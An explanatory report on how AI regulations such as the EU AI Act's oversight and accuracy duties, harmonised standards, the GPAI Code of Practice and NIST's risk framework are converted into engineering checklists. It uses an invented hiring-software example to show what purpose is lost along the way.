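# How AI rules become engineering checklists, and what is lost

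## How a legal duty becomes an engineering task

Rules for artificial intelligence mostly state broad aims. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and AI companies have their own policies on what they will build and release. Engineers receive these rules as tickets in a project tracker, automated tests, questionnaires and documents to sign. Lawyers, standards committees and compliance staff do most of this conversion. Their work can make a vague aim workable, but if done badly it produces a checklist that a company can complete without reducing the danger that prompted the rule.

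In this report, a *duty* is what a law, framework or policy requires someone to do or achieve, as worded in the text. A *control* is a specific measure an organisation adopts to meet a duty, such as a log, an approval step or a limit on access. *Evidence* is the record that shows a control exists or worked. A *proxy* is something measurable used in place of what the rule is meant to achieve, such as hours of training in place of skill. A *checklist* is any fixed list of items to do or confirm, including questionnaires and automated release checks. *Letter-compliance* means satisfying every item on a checklist, whether or not the risk has fallen.

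### The chain of conversion

A duty typically passes through six steps, with different people in charge of each.

| Step | Who decides | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legislators, or the authors of a framework or policy | Harms across many uses, but no particular system |
| Standard or guidance | Standards committees and regulators | The legal text and common engineering practice |
| Control | A company's lawyers, compliance staff and managers | Their own products, costs and deadlines |
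| Task or test | Product managers and engineers | The code and the wording of the ticket |
| Evidence | Whoever does the task | What the system did on the day |
| Assessment | An internal reviewer, outside auditor or public authority | The file, and sometimes the system |

Legislators know why the rule exists but have never seen the system it applies to. The engineers who know that system may have only one line of the rule to work from. The assessor comes last and relies heavily on what everyone else wrote down.

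When people at one step make a decision, those at the next also do not see the alternatives. An engineer given the ticket "add an override button" cannot tell whether anyone considered giving reviewers fewer cases, or hiding the machine's suggestion until they had formed a view.

### Three ways to write a rule

The company's share of this work depends on how the legislator wrote the duty. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes the means, such as installing a particular device or following a set procedure. A performance-based rule prescribes the result, for example a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for them and, usually, carry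 the plan out, without prescribing either the means or the result.

In their account, a performance rule works when the regulator can measure the result cheaply. When firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. The argument for management-based rules is strongest when firms differ and their harms are difficult to measure, because the firms know far more about their own operations than the government does.

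Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which catches rot but misses microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A meat processor must chart its production line, list the hazards at each stage, pick the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. The government can read the plan and records and take samples.

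A management-based rule therefore leaves the most conversion to the firm, which decides what counts as a hazard, how much of it is tolerable and which records will serve as proof. Some of these rules leave even more to the firm, such as a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call the approach's benefits potential because they arrive only if firms take the public goal seriously when they plan and then do what they planned.

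Legal duties about AI are among the harder ones to turn into engineering tasks. The systems differ widely and change within months, and instruments can't measure many of the harms, such as an unfair rejection.

### Article 14, from the text to the file

Article 14 of the AI Act illustrates each step from legal duty to engineering task. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists or as a safety part of a regulated product. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally, and its oversight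 duties are mainly in Article 26. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises that article as requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Under the article, the system must enable those staff to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests.

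This mixes the three kinds of rule. The stop button comes close to prescribing a means, as does a requirement that two people confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system. The central duty resembles a performance rule because it demands effective oversight, but it sets no measure or level of effectiveness. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the lack of a ground truth for "safe enough" against which to set a threshold. In practice, a performance rule with no number works much like a management-based one, because the provider has to decide what "effective" means for its own product.

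The next step is guidance, such as the non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and attaches measures to each. For automation bias it proposes training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment. In one worked example, an insulin system suggests an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer then analyses the responses to judge whether its staff can supervise the system. Most of the duty's purpose has survived so far, because the exercise directly tests whether people catch mistakes, but AESIA sets no pass mark for how many they should catch.

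Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. To choose controls, its compliance staff might start with questions like those in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which breaks Article 14 into numbered items. These include which design choices reduce automation bias, whether more than one person reviews each case, and whether reviewers can adjust a ranking. A company can answer these truthfully without knowing how often its customers' recruiters spot a bad ranking. If the staff settle on an override function and a yearly training course, recruiters can overrule the software, but the staff have left out the question of when recruiters would have the time or grounds to do so. They may also have left out what recruiters get to see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. A recruiter who opens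 only the top twenty applications won't correct a mistake at number three hundred.

The override function becomes a ticket. The engineer adds a button to the ranking screen and writes a test to confirm that pressing it moves the candidate and creates a log entry. The test checks the mechanism well, but it would pass even if no recruiter ever used the button.

The evidence is then a screenshot of the button and a list of employees who completed the course. Both go into the technical documentation, which AESIA explains is meant to give authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that EU countries authorise to check products) what they need to judge conformity. An assessor can confirm from this file that the button exists and that the staff took the course, but cannot tell whether anyone caught an error.

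### Do reviewers catch the errors?

That gap matters because the evidence suggests that people with a button and some training do not reliably catch mistakes. Ben Green reviewed that evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. He argued that the policies create a false sense of security, since they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm by relying on a human check that does not work.

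The closest test of the hiring example comes from the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade. To override the advice, participants only had to pick the other applicant.

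The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though they had the equivalent of the button, the explanation and the warning. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

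Expertise only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the AI was not real and its error rate was high.

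Training in AI has not solved the problem either. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some erroneous advice from a language model with doctors who received error-free advice. All had taken AI training and were free to ignore the model. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, though every doctor in the trial could have produced a training record like the one in the company's file.

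Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a set of legal requirements with help from an AI assistant. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and on most requirements the human and the assistant together did at least as well as the assistant alone. *EduPanel* (2026) falls in between. Experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, and they caught large errors more often than small ones.

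Catch rates probably differ partly because the tasks differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that oversight works only to the extent that errors are detectable, overseers can detect them and the available interventions have an effect. A court reviewer can check each recommendation against a stated requirement, but a recruiter has no comparable check because nobody finds out how the rejected applicant would have done. The controlled studies also mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The reported rates vary enormously and can be very low even among competent people with full power to override, so a company that wants to know its own rate has to measure it rather than infer it from these studies.

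Human intervention in automated decisions can be measured. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists several ways for those institutions to do so in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). These include tracking an error detection rate, periodically testing how staff decide without the machine, and planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The checklist also has an item on whether the override button is easy to reach.

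### Five kinds of loss

The hiring company's file went wrong in more than one way, so it helps to name the problems separately. The five categories below are a working method for sorting cases and don't rest on an established theory. One case can fit several.

*Omission* means that a duty, or part of one, has no checklist item. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The company wrote a ticket for overriding and booked a course on automation bias, but it created no item for detecting anomalies.

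In *substitution*, a proxy replaces the purpose. The company manages attendance at a course instead of vigilance. Less obvious proxies can also fail. The EDPS suggests override frequency as one indicator of working oversight, but Gaudeul and colleagues found that some people overrode the fair AI to follow their own discriminatory preferences. A high override count could therefore reflect either careful review or prejudice.

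*Loss of context* occurs when an item stays the same but the setting that gave it meaning changes. An override button means something different to a doctor checking one patient's insulin dose than to a recruiter with four hundred applications to clear by Friday. General documents make this loss more likely. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), that is not specific to any sector, so someone later has to adapt it to each one. The EDPS includes a little of the context with an item on the maximum workload per shift.

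A checklist item can also remain after the reason for it has gone, which is *ageing*. The training course covered last year's model, which the company has since replaced, but the certificates are still on file. The EDPS wants institutions to re-evaluate their oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

The last kind is *proof in place of effect*, where the evidence shows that a control exists but not whether it worked. Unlike in substitution, the control itself may be good, as AESIA's forced-error exercise is. But of the 32 documents the guide lists as ones that can help a company show conformity, the only one devoted to the exercise is a set of manuals describing the function, and none covers the results. A provider could supply all 32 for a system whose users had missed every planted error. DIN's table of contents shows that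 the draft European standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", and much will depend on whether companies must file the outcome of the test or only a description of it. The EDPS checklist does cover outcomes, but the EDPS offers it for self-assessment and says it is not designed as a formal compliance tool.

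## The EU AI Act: from articles to standards, tests and files

Article 14 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Engineers could implement a few of the others almost as written, but most depend on the meaning of a word such as "appropriate". The provider usually decides that meaning, as with "effective" in Article 14, although a committee of standards experts can take over part of the decision.

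### What the articles require

Articles 9 to 13 and 15 cover the system and its documentation, and Article 17 covers the organisation that builds it.

| Article | What the provider must do | Wording that leaves a judgement open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat this throughout its life | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
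| 10, data | Examine training, validation and test data for gaps and likely biases | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11, technical documentation | Write the file described in Annex IV before sale and keep it current | Little, because Annex IV lists the contents |
| 12, logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Traceability must be "appropriate" to the system's purpose |
| 13, information for deployers | Supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, performance and limits | The system must be "sufficiently transparent" |
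| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable level of each, hold it over the system's life, and declare the accuracy | The level must be "appropriate" |
| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities | Effort is proportionate to the organisation's size |

Article 12 is the easiest of these to turn into an engineering task. For remote biometric identification, an engineer can build the log without legal advice because the article lists its minimum contents: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

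Article 9, at the other extreme, requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges or what level is acceptable. The legislators did not set, for example, an acceptable number of unfair rejections per thousand job applications, and could hardly have done so in a law that also covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control. They did require the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. This leaves the provider less room to change the thresholds after seeing the results, but it still chooses them.

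Under Article 10, whether data are representative depends on where and on whom customers will use the system, so a dataset that is adequate for a system sold in Lisbon can be poor for one sold in Helsinki. Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

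Providers also have some say in whether the requirements apply to them. An AI component can make a product high-risk if it serves a safety function. Under the Omnibus, a component serves a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition because the old one risked covering too many systems.

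Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation. The provider has to describe the system, explain the main design choices, say where the data came from and set out its risk management. It must attach dated and signed test reports, and give the system's accuracy for each specific group of people on whom customers will use it. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, list the harmonised standards it applied, and include a plan for monitoring after sale. This file is more demanding than the one the hiring company assembled for human oversight, because it has to contain results. However, those results mostly describe the system's performance on test data and include little about what recruiters do with its output.

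### Who checks the file

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the legal requirements. For most of the Act's listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider does this itself under Annex VI, and no outside assessor has to review the documentation before the first sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

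Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system, reads the documentation and gets access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more tests or run tests itself, and as a last resort it can inspect the trained model. It also carries out periodic audits. This route mainly concerns biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Without either, a biometric provider must use a notified body, while a provider of hiring systems assesses itself against the text of the Act. AI in products such as toys or lifts follows the procedure in the law covering that product.

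After a provider assesses its own system, national authorities can still demand the file, have the system tested and order changes. But an official who opens the file will start from the provider's own account of what "acceptable" and "appropriate" meant.

### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a number

Article 15 requires the provider to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with its metrics, in the instructions for use. The provider therefore has to choose a metric, a dataset and a pass mark. The invented figures below illustrate how much depends on those choices.

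Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking software wants to know whether its product sends the right people to interview. It has a panel of senior recruiters read 1,000 old applications at length, and the panel finds 300 applicants suitable and 700 unsuitable. The company also has ordinary recruiters sort the same applications at their usual speed, and it decides in advance that the software must do at least as well as these recruiters. Then it runs the software twice, once with a high cut-off score and once with a lower one.

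| | Suitable applicants put through (of 300) | Unsuitable applicants put through (of 700) | Overall accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 240 | 120 | 82% | 80% |
| Software, strict cut-off | 210 | 50 | 86% | 70% |
| Software, lower cut-off | 255 | 160 | 79.5% | 85% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that match the panel's. With the strict cut-off, the software puts through 210 suitable applicants and turns away 650 unsuitable ones. That makes 860 correct decisions against the recruiters' 820, so it passes. Recall is the share of suitable applicants who get through. The software's recall is 70% and the recruiters' is 80%, so it fails. The software, the dataset and the rule for passing are the same in both cases.

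Either metric is defensible. Overall accuracy is easy to explain and counts every mistake, but it gives a wasted interview the same weight as a lost chance of a job, although the first harms the employer and the second harms the applicant. Recall counts only the lost chances, but a system could score 100% by putting everyone through. A careful company would declare both. Recall seems harder to leave out, since the Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights, but Article 15 refers only to "relevant" metrics without naming them.

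Lowering the cut-off reverses both verdicts. The software now passes on recall and fails on overall accuracy, though nobody has improved the model.

The dataset matters as much. Suppose 200 of the applicants have foreign qualifications and the panel found 60 of them suitable. With the strict cut-off, the software puts through 30 of those 60, and 180 of the other 240 suitable applicants. Recall is then 50% for people with foreign qualifications and 75% for everyone else. The documentation required by Annex IV would show this gap if the company treated foreign qualifications as a group worth reporting. If the old applications had come from customers who seldom attract such applicants, the test might have contained too few of them to show the difference. The panel may also share the prejudices of its trade, in which case copying them would raise the software's score.

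The company writes "accuracy: 86%" in the instructions and explains in the file that overall accuracy suits a general screening tool. The figure is correct, the file has an entry under every heading, and under Annex VI the company itself assesses whether the explanation is good enough. But a deployer cannot tell from the 86% figure that three in ten suitable applicants never reach an interview.

### Benchmarks in place of open words

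Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI have tried to make such choices in public for large language models. In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues derived 18 technical requirements from six ethical principles behind the Act, such as fairness and technical robustness. They then attached benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) to the requirements. They ran the benchmarks on 12 prominent models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

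Anyone can inspect and dispute this mapping, unlike a company's internal file. Guldimann and colleagues also reported that they could not reliably assess explainability, because researchers still lack the necessary tools and understanding of models, and that existing privacy benchmarks were inadequate. A checklist built only from the available benchmarks would omit those requirements or cover them badly.

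Testing a model on its own raises a further difficulty. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system with an intended purpose, and a general language model has none until somebody builds a product with it. A good robustness score would not show whether a hiring tool built on that model puts through enough suitable applicants. COMPL-AI also produces scores between 0 and 1 with no legal pass mark, so even a sound benchmark leaves open what counts as "appropriate".

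### How a standard acquires legal force

The legislators expected harmonised standards to fill in much of this detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. As the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has since 1985 set "essential requirements" and left the technical specifications to standards.

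The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. Its guidance on the standards lists the ten areas it asked for, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

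Experts nominated by the national bodies draft each standard in working groups. The draft then goes out for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally to a formal vote. After CEN-CENELEC publishes the standard, the European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows the standard meets the duties it covers. According to the Commission, the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. A provider can still ignore the standard and show compliance another way.

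The Commission reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. According to the Commission, the criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. An accuracy standard that fully met these criteria would have to choose between the hiring company's two metrics, or at least prescribe how to choose, which is a lot to ask of a text that covers every sector. A dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

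Because the work was running late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to speed it up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the joint Technical Board as the body that oversees the standards programme and ensures timely delivery. Under the decision, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

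CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Under the measures, though, a commenter might notice that a prescribed test misses some group of people, and the committee could still publish the standard and fix the test later. The Commission's review would then be the last chance to catch the fault before the standard gave a presumption of conformity.

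### One standard cited, the rest to come

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has now completed the route. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October. Providers who follow EN 18286 can therefore rely on the presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, chiefly those in Article 17. The Commission had asked for a new standard because it judged the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for that article.

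EN 18286 does little to solve the accuracy problem, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* declares that the standard "changes everything". Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, is defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations of any sector that provide AI systems. A company can follow an excellent procedure for selecting and approving metrics and still select overall accuracy.

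The standards that deal more directly with the systems are further behind. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's target for the accelerated group was the last quarter of the year. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of December 2026 would gain legal effect around the end of March 2027.

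These delays changed the law's timetable. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council said that late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the final regulation sets fixed dates. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay gives providers time to build to finished standards instead of guessing at them, but it also means that the people these systems assess wait longer for protection.

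The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, because the European Parliament and Council concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. The legislators themselves moved the duty closer to something a company can tick off, since a training course counts as a measure whether or not anyone learns from it.

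### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed in 2025, turns those duties into specific measures. The code is voluntary and does not carry the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

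Its transparency chapter turns the duty to document a model into a form. The provider fills in fields on the model's architecture and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Each field shows whether the information is for the Commission's AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. This conversion loses relatively little because the duty was already to supply information. The form makes missing information easy to spot, but it doesn't ensure that the information supplied is useful.

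The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must assess and mitigate that risk. Under the Code, they write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how they will evaluate models, what level of risk they will accept and which safeguards they will apply. Before releasing a model, they submit a report on how they applied the framework to it. The risks they must consider include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. As with Article 9, the provider defines what risk is acceptable, but here it must put the criteria in writing and give them to the AI Office.

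Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which requires the provider to allocate four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the measures on adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture", it offers implementation priorities but no such checklist. The stated reason is that Measure 8.1 most needed clarifying. Roles are also far easier to list than a culture, so the items on roles may get more attention than their share of the risk deserves.

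EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act rules then in force on 2 August 2026. From that date, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect the same day, and Mills notes that the Omnibus did not defer it. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide whether a provider's 86% was "appropriate".

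### Who should settle these questions?

Choosing between overall accuracy and recall is partly a technical matter, but it also involves deciding whose mistakes count. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, objects to leaving such decisions to private committees whose meetings are closed. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. In the opening letter, the Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to protect safety and fundamental rights.

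The group bases its legal argument on two judgments. In the 2016 James Elliott case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024, Euronews (2024) reported, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards even though they are copyrighted. The group reasons that people who write part of the law should follow the same openness rules as lawmakers. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also alleges that a few large companies dominate the work.

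The European Commission replied that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It said that it did not hold the minutes or the experts' affiliations, and that CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission pointed to public safeguards as well. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, but they do not vote or take part in drafting. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection after citation.

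The argument about timing is less convincing in practice than in law, because the committee has already made the choices by the time the Official Journal cites a standard. Outsiders can read a draft during the enquiry, but they can't see which alternatives the experts rejected or who argued against them. Under the October 2025 decision, comments on a draft may also have to wait for the next version.

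The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee, and neither can fully check. The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but it also said it had no official statistics. An "independent" expert may have corporate clients, which the complainants want disclosed.

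There is more to say in defence of industry's role. Writing a reproducible test for robustness requires people who have built AI systems, and companies are the main users of the result. Other interests also take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, runs the working group on risk management and quality management. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomed EN 18286 and said its experts had contributed from the beginning. In earlier written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission conceded that fundamental rights might be a new challenge for product-safety standards, and named rights organisations that had joined the work, such as 5Rights and Equinet.

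But taking part in standards work costs money. The European Commission gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for this work in all fields, not just AI. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that long procedures, their cost and a lack of skills still hold such groups back.

By April 2026 the inquiry had narrowed to transparency. In a letter to the Commission's president (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the committee. She noted that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. She closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026).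 Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) published her request that the Commission open up the process further.

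## NIST's framework, management standards and company policies

Companies also build AI controls from texts that no legislature wrote, mainly a NIST framework, an international standard they can be certified against, and their own safety policies. All three were voluntary at first, but American states have started to attach legal consequences to them.

### A framework to select from

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions with 72 subcategories in total. Each subcategory describes an outcome without prescribing how to achieve it.

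| Function | What the organisation works on | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | 19 | Procedures for retiring AI systems safely |
| Map | A system's purpose and setting, and the people it could affect | 18 | Defined and documented processes for human oversight |
| Measure | Tests and other assessments of the risks | 22 | An evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results |
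| Manage | Which risks to treat first, and how to respond when something goes wrong | 13 | A way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, and a person responsible for doing so |

The framework leaves each organisation to set its own level of acceptable risk. It therefore resembles the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer described, except that it is voluntary.

An online companion, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for every subcategory, along with questions to answer in writing and further reading. NIST tells readers that the Playbook is not a checklist and that they need not complete all of it. A profile helps them choose by selecting and adapting the outcomes that matter for one sector, use or type of risk.

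This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank use the same framework. It also means two companies can truthfully claim to follow it while sharing hardly any controls.

### From a subcategory to a record

The best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024. It covers 12 risks of systems that produce text, images or other content and suggests just over 200 actions. One of the risks is confabulation, NIST's term for a model confidently presenting false content.

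Under the subcategory Measure 2.5, an organisation should show that its system is valid and reliable, and document how far that finding holds outside the conditions in which it developed the system. Here the profile suggests checking the sources and citations in the system's outputs, before release and during ongoing monitoring.

Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking software adds a language model that summarises each application and links every statement to a passage in the CV. The compliance staff select the action on citations. A product manager turns it into a ticket that requires staff to check the links in 200 summaries before release and allows no more than 3% of statements to lack support. Reviewers check 1,000 statements and find that the linked passage does not support 25 of them, or 2.5%, so the feature passes.

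But those 25 statements are spread over 22 summaries, so 11% of the applicants have something false written about them. The manager set the limit per statement because that was the natural unit for the test, but applicants care about their own summary. The test also misses summaries that leave out a qualification, since every remaining statement has a good source. Measure 2.5 is broad enough to cover these omissions, because a summary with missing qualifications is hardly valid, but the company selected only the narrower action on citations.

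The record is a short report with the date, the model version, the sample and the error rate. It also notes that all 200 CVs were in English. That note meets the second half of Measure 2.5 and may be the most useful line in the file, because the next engineer can use it to decide when to repeat the test. But the ticket omits the continuing monitoring. If the supplier updates the model, the report will cover only the old version.

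Even so, more of the purpose survives here than in the override button's test, because somebody compared the system's outputs with the truth.

### Newer profiles

NIST has since begun work on more profiles. KPMG (2026) describes a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which extends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and complements its AI framework. Some of the items Inside Privacy lists from the draft are nearly engineering tasks already, such as giving each AI system its own identity and credentials, or regularly testing backups of critical AI assets. Another is for organisations to define when to disable an AI system's autonomy while responding to a risk. An engineer can build the mechanism for doing this, but someone else has to decide how much evidence of trouble justifies using it.

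*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines NIST's plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. A concept note comes before a draft, so in April 2026 a power company could not yet select outcomes from the profile.

KPMG also pointed out that although the Cyber AI Profile is voluntary, regulators might use it as a benchmark for diligence. Texas has gone further and written a NIST profile into a statute.

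### When advice becomes a defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act came into force on 1 January 2026, IAPP reported. The act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The state's attorney general enforces the bans. The penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation that a court decides cannot be cured.

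A company escapes liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with NIST's latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. A company that learns of the violation through testing or feedback has the same defence without having to follow any framework. The profile probably matters most when a violation can't be fixed, because the Act already gives companies 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue.

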